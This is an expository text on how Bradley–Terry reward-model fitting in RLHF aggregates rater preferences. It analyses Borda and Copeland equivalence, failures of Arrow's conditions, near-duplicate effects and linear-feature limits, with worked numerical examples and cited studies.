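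Xing used this release to test whether one score per model could explain the votes. He removed ties, which made up 31% of the total, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected part of the graph had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, so it had 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 independent loops.

Random variation alone would make the cycle sums differ from zero. To allow for this, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. In the real data, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, measured by weighted squares, was variation that no set of scores could reproduce. The simulations averaged 2.5%, and fewer than one in a hundred reached 4.2%. This is fairly strong evidence that no single set of scores generated the votes.

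The misfit was small, however. Xing estimated that using the best scores in place of the observed percentages lost 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and perhaps 0.0013 after correcting for chance. No individual loop stood out, so the result doesn't identify a majority cycle among particular models. Counting ties as half a win for each side also raised the probability of a chance result from 0.8% to about 6%.

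Xing's explanation is that visitors notice some differences between answers more easily than others. He acknowledges that combining votes from many people and prompts could have the same effect. For example, if one model were best at code, another at poetry and a third at translation, the cycle sums would partly reflect which prompts visitors submitted.

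## What Bradley–Terry fitting does with three or more linked responses

The fit can reproduce raters' votes exactly if the comparison graph has no loops, but otherwise it can often only approximate them. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fit ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

### Fitted wins equal observed wins

Suppose raters compare x with y n(x, y) times and pick x in a share p(x, y) of those comparisons. For one pair, the slope of the average loss is σ(d) − p, where d is x's lead. If x appears in several pairs, the slopes add up. Raising r(x) slightly while holding the other scores fixed therefore changes the total loss at the rate

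Σ n(x, y) × [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x, y)],

where Σ adds over every response y that raters compared with x. At the best fit, this rate is zero for every response, so

Σ n(x, y) × σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ n(x, y) × p(x, y).

The right side is the number of comparisons that x won, and the left side is the number it would win on average if the scores were correct. The fit therefore matches each response's total wins, but it can be wrong about every pair as long as the errors for each response cancel.

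In the sleep example, each response wins two thirds of the votes against one rival and one third against the other, which adds up to one win in two comparisons. Equal scores predict half the votes against each rival, which also adds up to one win. So the fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although every real vote was 2 to 1.

### Why the ranking follows the Borda score

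A response's Borda score is its average share of preferences against the other responses. Suppose there are m responses, each with its own freely chosen score, and raters compare every pair equally often. Dividing the condition above by the number of comparisons per pair gives

Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = (m − 1) × Borda(x),

where the sum leaves out x itself. To compare two responses, we need the same sum for both, but each one's sum leaves out a different response. We can fix this by adding one half to each side. Since σ(0) = 1/2, the extra half on the left is x's fitted result against itself, and the left side becomes f(r(x)), where

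f(t) = σ(t − r(1)) + σ(t − r(2)) + … + σ(t − r(m)).

The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, so x has a higher fitted score than z exactly when x has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues give a more general version, in which the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from one distribution, such as the outputs of a language model. The proof is nearly the same, except that the average gives more weight to opponents that are more likely to be drawn, and a response paired with itself counts as half a win.

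Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of fitted and observed wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, but these early versions assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the data. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, stated the result in nearly its modern form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated it for RLHF, where the labels come from people who may want different things.

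Siththaranjan and colleagues also added a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores to the loss, because the loss alone may have no minimum. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that with this penalty a response's observed win rate equals its fitted win rate plus a multiple of its score. That total increases with the score, so ranking responses by score still gives the Borda ranking.

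We can also read x's Borda score as an average percentile, meaning the percentage of responses that a rater likes less than x, averaged over raters. The fit uses only how raters order the responses, so if a rater moves x up past five others, x's percentile rises by the same amount whether the rater cares a great deal about the difference or hardly at all.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the result with simulated comparisons among options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its number to everyone. Each option from 0.8 upwards was worth twice its number to half the population and nothing to the other half, so its average value was still its number. Option 1 therefore had the highest average value, but we calculate that its Borda score was only 0.55, the same as that of option 0.45. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores, not the average values.

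Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orders match if raters' departures from the average value are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every response. This seems plausible if the departures are careless mistakes, but much less so when one response divides raters and another doesn't.

### A third response reverses the order of two others

Because the Borda score counts a response's results against all the others, raters' opinions of c can affect the order of a and b. Suppose five raters judge every pair, and consider two possible profiles:

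| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters, best first | a, b, c | a, c, b |
| Two raters, best first | b, c, a | b, a, c |
| a against b | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |
| a against c | 3 to 2 | 5 to 0 |
| b against c | 5 to 0 | 2 to 3 |
| Borda scores of a, b, c | 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Fitted scores of a, b, c | 1.24, 1.55, 0 | 1.55, 0.31, 0 |

We can check the fitted scores by adding up each response's predicted vote shares and comparing the total with the observed one. In profile 1, the predicted shares for a are 42% against b and 78% against c, which add up to 1.2, as do the observed 60% and 60%. For b, they are 58% against a and 82% against c, which add up to 1.4, as do the observed 40% and 100%. In profile 2, the predicted shares for a are 78% against b and 82% against c, which add up to 1.6, as do the observed 60% and 100%. For b, they are 22% against a and 58% against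 c, which add up to 0.8, as do the observed 40% and 40%.

The same three raters prefer a to b in both profiles, and the same two prefer b to a. Only c's position in the raters' rankings changes. Yet the Bradley–Terry fit ranks b above a in profile 1 and a above b in profile 2, so it violates Arrow's independence condition.

Most raters in Profile 1 prefer a to b, a to c and b to c, so there is no majority cycle and the majority ranking is a, b, c. The fit contradicts this ranking because three raters put a first but the other two put it last, while nobody puts b last. Halpern and colleagues describe this behaviour as typical of the Borda count, which favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones.

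With β at 0.1, training to the exact optimum would multiply the odds of writing b rather than a by about 21 in profile 1, and the odds of writing a rather than b by roughly 240,000 in profile 2. Direct preference optimisation fits the same loss, so under the same assumptions the ratio of a response's new probability to its probability under the starting model also increases with its Borda score.

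Breaking independence also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In profile 1, the three raters who like a best could claim to prefer c to b. The votes on a don't change, but b's Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and a comes first with 0.6. Paid raters may not care enough to do this, but users who want to change a product might.

### Arrow's independence and Luce's independence

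The Bradley–Terry model assumes a condition called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is different from Arrow's condition of the same name. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore does not necessarily satisfy Arrow's condition.

Luce's independence condition is about one chooser facing different menus. In Luce's model, the chance that the chooser picks option a from a menu is e^(r(a)) divided by the sum of e^(r(y)) over every option y on the menu. The odds of a over b are then e^(r(a) − r(b)), whether or not c is on the menu.

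Arrow's condition compares a rule's results across different profiles, such as profiles 1 and 2. The fitted scores in each profile satisfy Luce's condition, since the odds of a over b are the same with or without c on the menu. Those odds are 0.74 in profile 1 and 3.46 in profile 2. Because they fall on opposite sides of 1, the fitting procedure reverses the order of a and b between the profiles, and so it fails Arrow's condition. Luce's condition holds the scores fixed and changes the menu, so it doesn't cover what happens to the scores when raters change their minds about c.

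A group of perfectly consistent raters can also violate Luce's condition. In the sleep example, a randomly chosen rater picks a over b with odds of 2 to 1. If we offer all three responses, each is one rater's favourite, so the odds of a over b fall to even. The Bradley–Terry model mistakenly treats the three raters here as one noisy chooser.

Another test is to remove c from the data and refit. In profile 1, this leaves only the 3-to-2 vote for a over b, so a leads b by 0.41. With c included, a trails b by 0.31. Arrow's condition doesn't cover this case because his theorem assumes a fixed list of alternatives. Developers change that list whenever they sample new responses.

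### The choice of pairs

The developer can also change the ranking by collecting more labels on some pairs than on others, because extra labels on a pair pull the fit towards the vote on that pair. Suppose raters in profile 1 keep their preferences, but the developer collects twice as many labels comparing a with b as for either other pair. The best fit then gives a and b the same score, 1.39, with c at 0. If the developer collects four times as many, a leads b by 0.19.

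This can happen unintentionally. If a language model writes a and b each twice as often as c, and the developer draws pairs independently from its outputs, a and b will meet twice as often as either meets c. The general Borda result still holds, but the opponents have different weights. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that a developer may also oversample long or controversial responses, which changes the voting rule that the fit implements. Responses may then face such different opponents that their win rates are no longer directly comparable.

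The fit makes some allowance for the strength of opponents. If one set of scores reproduces the true percentages on every pair, the fitted wins under those scores equal the observed wins no matter how often raters compare each pair. With enough labels, and with comparisons linking all the responses, the developer would recover the same scores from any selection of pairs. The selection matters when no single set of scores fits every pair, which is also when raters' disagreement makes the choice of voting rule important.

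### Near-duplicate responses

A language model often gives the same answer in several wordings. In voting theory, copies of a candidate are called clones, and a rule is independent of clones if adding them doesn't change the result. Nicolaus Tideman introduced this condition in 1987, and the Borda count fails it.

Suppose seven raters rank a over b over c, and three rank b over c over a. If they compare every pair, a wins 70% of the votes against each rival, and its fitted Bradley–Terry score is 0.16 higher than b's. Suppose the raters also compare a reworded copy of c, which they all rank next to the original and half of them prefer to it. The Borda score, or average share of votes won, is then 0.70 for a and 0.77 for b, and b's fitted score is 0.27 higher than a's.

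Seven in ten raters still like a best, and there is no new information about a or b. The order changed because every rater prefers b to c, so the copy of c gives b another unanimous win but gives a only another 7-to-3 win. A developer who samples more wordings of c gives c more influence over the ranking, even though c cannot come first.

Procaccia and colleagues study a more realistic case, in which the new response is very similar, but not identical, to an existing one. They call a method robust if, for any small amount chosen in advance, adding a close enough copy changes every existing score by no more than that amount and gives the copy nearly the same score as its original. They prove that the standard fit with a penalty isn't robust.

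Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a single prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance had the highest average score when the reward model was trained on the original data, but descriptions about art came first when it was trained on data with added near-duplicates.

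To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point in space, and its weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. For example, points at three corners of a square might have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a new point very close to one of the points with weight 0.375 raises the combined weight at that corner only to 0.42, so the two points mostly share the original weight instead of doubling it. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust if raters' values change smoothly across the space. In the Paris experiment, its average scores for the three topics stayed roughly the same when they added the near-duplicates.

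In the example with ten raters, giving c and its copy each half of c's original weight restores a's lead. But the developer has to decide which responses count as similar. Two answers about a drug may differ only in the dose, and a distance measure based on wording could treat them as near-duplicates even if one is dangerous.

The experiment doesn't show how often near-duplicates change rankings in real training, because the raters were simulated and, as Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary answers to the prompt might not divide so sharply into topics. The weighted fit still violates Arrow's independence condition. If equal shares of the space lie closest to a, b and c, all three have the same weight, and the reversal between profiles 1 and 2 remains.

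### Taking the majority first

A developer with several labels for each pair can take a majority vote on every pair and then fit the model only to the winners. Halpern and colleagues say that many developers do this, treating the minority labels as noise. Discarding those labels changes the voting rule.

Xiao and colleagues show that fitting majority labels on every pair ranks responses by Copeland score, the number of majority wins each has. This follows from the Borda proof because each share p(x, y) is 1 if the majority prefers x and 0 if it prefers y, so adding a response's shares counts its majority wins.

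In profile 1, a has two majority wins, b has one and c has none. Fitting the majority labels therefore puts a first, while fitting all the raters' labels puts b first. The Copeland ranking always agrees with the majorities when they form a consistent ranking, and always puts a Condorcet winner first. But the developer needs several labels for every pair, which comes to 180 labels for one prompt with nine responses and five raters per pair.

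### When no finite scores are best

Xiao and colleagues derive their result by setting the slope of the loss to zero, which assumes that some finite set of scores minimises the loss. No finite set does so in profile 1. After the majority vote, a has won both its comparisons. Its fitted wins are always less than two because σ never reaches 1, so the loss keeps falling as a's score rises.

A finite best fit exists, and is unique up to adding the same constant to every score, if and only if each group has at least one win over the other however we divide the responses into two groups. If one group never loses to the other, raising all its scores by the same amount always improves the predictions between the groups and leaves those within each group unchanged, so no finite set of scores fits best. All the earlier fits to profiles 1 and 2 meet this condition, even though one pair is unanimous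 in each profile, because every response wins at least one vote against some rival.

Xiao and colleagues' main claim is that the fit always puts a Condorcet winner first, but the missing minimum leaves a gap in their proof. A Condorcet winner wins all its majority comparisons, so it never has a finite best score, and the proof fails in every case the claim covers.

Adding a penalty on large scores ensures that the loss always has a minimum, and the ranking then follows the number of majority wins. Stopping training early also works if all scores start equal and the developer adjusts them in very small steps. Whenever two responses have equal scores, the next step raises the score of the one with more wins relative to the other's, so the other can't overtake it.

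### One label for every pair

Xiao and colleagues apply the same result to data in which each pair has only one label. The shares are again 0 or 1, so the fit ranks responses by how many comparisons they won. They argue that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice, since a response that wins all its comparisons will rank first.

But a response that most raters prefer to each alternative can still lose some of its labels. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one response to each of nine others, and a different random rater labels each pair. The response is a Condorcet winner in the population, but the chance that it wins all nine labels is 0.6⁹, or about 1%.

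If each pair of responses gets a single label from a random rater, a response's expected number of wins is the sum, over its opponents, of the share of the population that prefers it. This sum is its Borda score multiplied by the number of opponents. Counting wins therefore gives a noisy version of the Borda count, whereas finding the raters' majority preference on each pair first and then counting wins gives their Copeland ranking.

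Profile 1 shows the difference. If a random rater labels each pair, there are three possible results:

- b wins against both rivals, with probability 40%.
- a wins against both rivals, with probability 36%.
- The labels form a cycle and all three responses tie, with probability 24%.

So *b* comes first more often than *a*, as it does under the Borda count. But majority labels from all five raters always put *a* first.

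Having only one label per pair also often leaves the fit without a finite solution. With three responses, there are eight possible results. Six give a consistent ranking, for which no finite scores are best, so the gaps between scores keep growing unless the fit uses a penalty or stops early. The other two are cycles, for which the best scores are finite but all equal.

### When some pairs are missing

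Xiao and colleagues assume that raters label every pair of responses. Comparisons taken from one InstructGPT ranking meet this assumption, but most datasets leave out many pairs. When pairs are missing, their result can fail even if every label agrees with one clear ranking.

Suppose the ranking from best to worst is a, b, c, d, e, f. The developer compares c with a, b and d, and d with e and f, collecting one label per pair. Every label follows the ranking. But c wins only one of its three comparisons while d wins two of its three, because c was compared with the two best responses and d with the two worst.

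With a penalty of half the sum of the squared scores added to the total loss, the best fit puts d (0.16) above c (−0.16), even though c won the only comparison between them. With a penalty one tenth as strong, c scores 0.49 above d, so their order depends on a training setting that has nothing to do with the raters. If raters had labelled all 15 pairs, c would have three wins and d two, and c would score above d at any penalty strength.

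This weakens the argument that Xiao and colleagues' theorem explains the success of RLHF. The theorem requires all the comparisons, and its conclusion is about the labels, which may differ from what most raters want. A simpler explanation is that many pairs contain one response that nearly everyone prefers, so most reasonable voting rules would give the same result.

### The Copeland score and independence

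Taking the majority label for each pair first doesn't restore Arrow's independence condition. The label for a and b depends only on how raters order those two, but their Copeland scores also count their wins against other responses.

With three responses, changing raters' opinions of c can turn a's lead over b into a tie. With four, it can reverse the order:

| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
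| Rater 1 | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d |
| Rater 2 | b, c, d, a | b, a, c, d |
| Rater 3 | c, d, a, b | a, b, c, d |
| Majority wins of a | 1 | 3 |
| Majority wins of b | 2 | 2 |

In both profiles, raters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, and rater 2 prefers b to a. In the first profile, a beats b but loses to c and d, while b beats c and d. The fit therefore puts b above a by 1.10. In the second profile, a beats every other response, so a fit with a penalty puts a above b.

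The first profile is the sleep example with a fourth response, d, added directly below c in every ranking. Without d, each of the three responses had one majority win. Adding d, a slightly worse version of the warm reply, moved b and c ahead of a, so near-duplicates can change the Copeland ranking too.

### Which of Arrow's conditions each procedure keeps

Without a penalty, none of these procedures meets unrestricted domain. If all raters have the same ranking, for example, no finite scores are best. With a penalty, every profile gives one set of scores, and sorting by score always gives a complete and transitive ranking. The first two of Arrow's conditions then hold, and the procedures differ on the other three:

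| Labels in the fit | Ranking follows | Weak Pareto | Independence | Non-dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater's label on every pair | Borda score | Yes | No | Yes |
| A majority label on every pair | Copeland score | Yes | No | Yes |
| One label on every pair, from two or more raters | Number of labels won | No | No | Yes |
| One label on every pair, all from one rater | That rater's ranking | Yes | Yes | No |

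The Borda score satisfies weak Pareto. If every rater prefers a to b, then any rater who prefers b to another response c also prefers a to c. So a gets at least as many votes as b against every other response, and it gets all the votes between the two. The Copeland score also satisfies weak Pareto, because a beats every response that b beats, and beats b as well.

The argument fails when different people label different pairs. Suppose both raters prefer a to b. Rater 1 ranks c first, then a, then b, and labels a against c. Rater 2 ranks a first, then b, then c, and labels b against c. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, so all three tie, although weak Pareto requires a to be above b. If rater 1 had the same ranking as rater 2, a would have two wins and b one, putting a above b. The result for a and b would change even though neither rater's order of them did, so the example also violates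 independence.

The last row could describe the data from a single InstructGPT prompt. If one contractor ranks all the responses and each response has its own score, the penalized fit returns that contractor's ranking. The fit satisfies independence because the contractor is a dictator in Arrow's sense among those responses.

By Arrow's theorem, every row must have at least one "no". The Borda score's "no" is for independence, and Maskin considers Arrow's version of that condition too strict (*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*). The table also assumes that the developer can choose each response's score freely. If each score must be a weighted sum of fixed features, the fit can fail weak Pareto even when every rater has labelled every pair, according to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025).

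## How shared features link comparisons from different prompts

If every prompt has one pair of responses and every response gets its own freely chosen score, a Bradley–Terry fit agrees with the majority on every pair. But a reward model computes each score from features of the text, such as its length or tone, using the same calculation for every prompt. A vote on one prompt therefore affects the scores of responses to other prompts, and votes can conflict even if no response appears in more than one comparison.

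### Three prompts and three styles

In this hypothetical example, three prompts each have one pair of responses, and every response is concise, detailed or hedged (full of warnings and qualifications).

| Prompt | Two thirds of raters prefer | One third prefer |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get red wine out of a shirt? | Concise | Detailed |
| How does a mortgage work? | Detailed | Hedged |
| Could this mole be cancer? | Hedged | Concise |

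The comparison graph has six responses and three separate edges, so it has no loops. Fitting a separate score for each response would give each majority's choice a lead of 0.69 and match all three votes exactly.

Now suppose the score depends only on style, so two responses in the same style get the same score. To match the majorities, concise would have to score above detailed, detailed above hedged, and hedged above concise, which is impossible. The styles form a loop with the same cycle sum as the sleep example, 2.08. As in that example, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three styles the same score, so it predicts an even split on every prompt and misses every majority.

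The developer could choose scores that match two of the majorities exactly, but the error on the third would raise the average loss to 0.81 per label. The average loss is 0.69 with equal scores and 0.64 with separate scores.

### A test for linear scores

A style-only score is a simple kind of linear score, which multiplies each feature of a response by a weight and adds up the results. The last layer of a reward model usually works this way, using features that the earlier layers compute.

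Each pair has a vector v, equal to the features of the response the majority prefers minus those of the rejected response. If w is the list of weights, the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score is w·v, the sum of each weight times the matching entry of v. The scores satisfy every majority label if w·v is positive for every pair.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, use a theorem of the mathematician Paul Gordan to say when such weights exist. They exist unless we can multiply each v by a number that is zero or more, with at least one number above zero, so that the results add up to zero:

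μ₁v₁ + μ₂v₂ + … + μₖvₖ = 0.

If the vectors cancel in this way, the leads w·v, multiplied by the same numbers, also add up to zero, so the leads cannot all be positive. Conversely, if no weighted average of the vectors is zero, one of these averages lies closest to zero, and using it as w makes every lead positive.

In the style example, we can write concise as (1, 0, 0), detailed as (0, 1, 0) and hedged as (0, 0, 1). The three vectors are then (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1). They add up to zero, so no weights can satisfy all three labels.

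The vectors from a majority cycle among responses to a single prompt cancel whatever the features are, because the cycle adds each response's features once and subtracts them once. In the style example, the features of six different responses cancel only because responses in the same style have identical features.

Having more features makes such cancellation less likely. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that d features are enough to match any consistent set of majorities among up to d + 1 responses, as long as the responses' features are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three responses lying on one line. With 768 features, the guarantee covers up to 769 responses, so it would not cover a dataset the size of the one used to train InstructGPT's reward model, which came from about 33,000 prompts. The test describes only what the last layer can do with a fixed set of features,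 but developers usually train the earlier layers too, which changes the features.

### Conflict between people or a model that is too simple

Two very different populations could produce the votes in the style example.

In the first case, raters have the same taste in style whatever the prompt, and a third of them hold each of the rankings from the sleep example, with concise, detailed and hedged in place of a, b and c. Every prompt then has a majority cycle, which the developer has not seen because the data include only one pair of responses per prompt.

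In the second population, raters' tastes depend on the prompt. Most want a quick answer about the stain, a full explanation of the mortgage and a cautious answer about the mole, and one person can sensibly want all three. Even if every rater agreed on all three prompts, a score based only on style would still be too simple to match their votes. These raters have no single ranking of the styles, so there is no profile of style rankings for Arrow's theorem to apply to.

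Richer features solve the problem in the second population. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that a linear score only has to be linear in the features the developer chooses. A preference that looks nonlinear in the raw properties of a response can become linear with richer features. Here the developer could add features such as "concise answer to a practical question", and the three vectors would no longer cancel.

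The same features would also match the three votes in the first population, but only because raters haven't compared the other pairs. If they compared all three styles on the mortgage prompt, the cycle would appear, and no features could remove it.

A developer who knows which rater gave each label can sometimes tell the two populations apart by applying the linear test to each rater's labels separately. In the first population, every rater's labels pass but the majority labels fail, which suggests a conflict between people. In the second, the labels of any rater who sides with the majority on all three prompts fail, which suggests that the features are too coarse. A careless answer can also make a rater's labels fail, so the developer would need to repeat some questions.

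If the developer adds enough features specific to each prompt, every response effectively has its own score again. The comparisons then no longer conflict, but they also provide no information about new prompts.

Linear preferences don't prevent real conflict either. As the length and warmth example showed, linear raters can rank three responses in all six ways if the responses' features don't lie on a line. For longer lists, linearity rules out most rankings. With two features, for example, linear raters can produce at most 90 of the 3,628,800 strict rankings of ten responses. But Arrow's theorem still applies to a list that contains even one free triple.

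### What finer features do to the loss

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure how the choice of features affects the fit. Suppose a share p of raters prefers one response to another. Let q be the average of p over all the pairs for that prompt that have the same features, and let s be the share that the scores predict. The excess loss is the amount by which the loss exceeds the lowest possible loss, which a developer would get by predicting p exactly for every pair. It splits into two terms:

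excess loss = average of D(p, q) + average of D(q, s),

where D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the extra loss from predicting q when the true share is p.

The first term, which Dong and colleagues call the embedding loss, comes from treating different responses as identical. The second, the agreement cost, arises when the scores fail to reproduce the averaged shares q. The split is exact because a score makes the same prediction for all pairs with the same features, so only the average share among those pairs affects the second term.

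Their example has one prompt and three responses, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the same cycle of 2-to-1 majorities as the sleep example. A score that uses only the first feature must rate the first and third responses equally. Using both features distinguishes all three responses but reveals the cycle, which no score can fit.

We can calculate both terms for this example using the best possible score in each case. Dong and colleagues draw the two responses in each pair independently, so a third of the draws pair a response with itself and add nothing to the loss.

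| Features used | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total | Lower bound on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| The first only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Both | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.012 |

Using both features changes which term contains the loss, but the total stays the same.

The last column is the main theorem of Dong and colleagues. It states that the excess loss is at least

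2e + (ℓ²/2) × C.

Here e is the average squared difference between p and q. C is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least 1/2 + δ, for a chosen margin δ. C gives less weight to cycles that contain a lopsided vote. ℓ is the log-odds of a vote of exactly 1/2 + δ.

The second term comes from the cycle sum, which is at least 3ℓ in a cycle with margin δ. The errors in the scores' leads over the three pairs must therefore add up to at least 3ℓ. The total squared error is smallest when the three errors are equal, and the theorem gives the corresponding minimum loss.

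As features become finer, e either falls or stays the same. Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on C that rises or stays the same as features become finer. They conclude that very coarse and very fine features can both be worse than features of intermediate fineness.

That conclusion doesn't follow for a model that the developer fits exactly. If each larger set of features contains the smaller one, the larger set can produce every score the smaller one can, because the developer can give the extra features no influence. Adding features therefore can't raise the lowest possible total loss. The agreement cost can rise, but only if the embedding loss falls by at least as much. In the example, the lower bound falls from 0.037 to 0.012 while the real total doesn't change, so changes in the bound are a poor guide to changes in the real loss.

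The theorem also requires the scores' predictions to be no further from an even split than the averaged votes. Dong and colleagues call this a mild condition, but an ordinary fit can violate it. In the earlier example with 60% majorities for a over b, b over c and a over c, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts that 63% prefer a to c.

Dong and colleagues tested the split on simulated raters and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human preferences between chatbot answers). They computed features of the real items with pretrained text models, varied the number of features, and gave one score to each group of items with identical features. As the number of features grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

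The rising agreement cost suggests that coarse features had masked preferences that no single score can fit. These preferences need not form majority cycles, since the percentages can be inconsistent without a cycle. The rise in the total is harder to interpret. Overfitting doesn't explain it, because Dong and colleagues fitted and measured the scores on the same data. If each larger set of features contained the smaller one, the fitting procedure probably stopped before finding the best scores.

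They extend the split to direct preference optimisation, with similar results. But in those experiments they averaged a fixed model's scores within each group instead of refitting them, which alone could raise the total.

They also consider repeated training, in which the developer refits the features and scores and then shifts the model towards higher-scoring responses. Neither term is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next, and the process can settle only when every response the model still produces has the same score. In a simulation of ten rounds, the total excess loss rose. But their update, unlike standard RLHF, has no penalty for moving away from the original model.

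The split doesn't distinguish conflict among people from a model that is too simple for the prompts. In the style example, the two responses to each prompt have different styles, so the embedding loss is zero and the whole excess counts as agreement cost, even if raters were unanimous on every prompt. Adding features that identify the type of prompt would reduce the agreement cost to zero, so richer features can lower this term as well as raise it. The lower bound doesn't detect the problem either, because it is based on cycles among three responses to the same prompt.

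### How a linear fit can overrule everyone

Passing the linear test means that suitable weights exist, but a Bradley–Terry fit may not find them. Micha, Luise Ge and their colleagues proved that linear fitting can violate weak Pareto by ranking one response above another that every rater prefers. Their result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and many other convex losses.

Their proof uses six responses, but four are enough. Suppose three raters judge four responses by how detailed and how warm they are. Raters 1 and 2 like both qualities but care twice as much about warmth as about detail. Rater 3 dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth. Each rater labels all six pairs of responses.

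| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to raters 1 and 2 | Value to rater 3 | Fitted lead over c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 7 | −3 | 0.867 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 0.538 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| d | 0.99 | 1.01 | 3.01 | −0.99 | −0.001 |

All three raters prefer d to c, but the fit puts c above d. The best-fitting weights are about 0.33 for detail and 0.21 for warmth, so d loses more for being less detailed than it gains for being warmer. The weights of raters 1 and 2 would do better, since they match the majority preference on every pair, including this one. A fit with a separate score for each response would also put d above c, because it would produce the Borda ranking, which always places a unanimously preferred response higher.

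*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, by Hollender and Kraiczy, explains the failure by comparing the weights to a limited budget. Raters disagree about the other five pairs, which keeps the weights small, because very large weights would give confident predictions that many labels contradict. The fit then sets the weights mostly to suit pairs whose features differ a lot, where a wrong prediction adds more to the loss. Since c and d are almost identical, their order has little effect on the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that if the developer limits the size of the weights directly, unanimity can fail with only one rater.

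A gap of 0.001 between two nearly identical responses hardly matters in itself, but the developer will use the same weights to score new responses. Suppose the language model writes a new response with 0 for detail and 2 for warmth. All three raters would prefer it to c, yet it would score 0.12 lower. With β at 0.1, training to the exact optimum would divide the odds of the model producing it rather than c by about 3.3.

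Taking majority votes before fitting doesn't solve this. Micha and colleagues prove that any rule that always returns a linear ranking and uses only the majority's choice on each pair must fail weak Pareto. Such a rule treats a 3-to-0 vote the same as a 2-to-1 vote. If no linear score matches every majority, the rule has to overrule some of them, and its input doesn't show which ones were unanimous.

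### Repairs and their limits

Micha and colleagues propose a rule called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top, trying responses in order of their Copeland scores. Each position goes to the first response that can hold it under some linear score that agrees with every unanimous preference and keeps the positions already filled. The resulting ranking satisfies weak Pareto, and it matches the majority ranking whenever one exists and a linear score can produce it.

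The rule assumes that each rater's ranking is linear in the chosen features, which guarantees that some linear score agrees with all the unanimous preferences. Without this assumption, the rule may be unable to fill even the first position. Arrow's theorem still applies because the responses can include a free triple. Since the rule has no dictator, it must fail Arrow's independence condition.

Hollender and Kraiczy used more flexible scores but kept the usual way of fitting them. They prove that unanimity can still fail if the score is a polynomial in the features, whatever degree the developer fixes in advance. Their counterexample needs four responses for degree 1, eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and a limit on the size of the weights.

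Each proof fixes the size of the reward model first and then chooses responses that make that model fail, so these results don't show that a large model will fail on a particular dataset. For any fixed list of responses with distinct features, a flexible enough model could give each response its own score, and the problem would disappear if raters compared every pair.

Changing the data works better in theory. Suppose the differences in features between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Then, by symmetry, fitting with the Bradley–Terry loss gives weights proportional to the average of the raters' own weights, after each rater's weights are rescaled to the same length. This average must not be zero, as it would be for two raters with exactly opposite tastes. If every rater prefers one response to another, the fitted weights also give it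 a higher score, even if nobody has compared the two. With the three raters above, nearly all the weight would go to warmth, and d would score above c.

The majority can still lose, because the average includes rater 3's weights, while the majority ranking is always that of raters 1 and 2, who have identical preferences. Sampling evenly is also hard in practice, because developers compare responses that a language model writes, and those won't cover every combination of features equally.

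Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind a use where the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* treats each principle as one direction in the space of features, which it calls a useful first approximation. Requiring unanimity is more useful here than with human raters, because a few principles will often agree about a pair, while hundreds of people rarely will.

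Nasipuri and colleagues leave the comparisons unchanged and add a separate correction to each response's linear score. They look for the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference and every majority preference. If the majority preferences contain cycles, they first drop enough of them to break the cycles, but never drop a unanimous preference. Once no cycles remain, a solution always exists.

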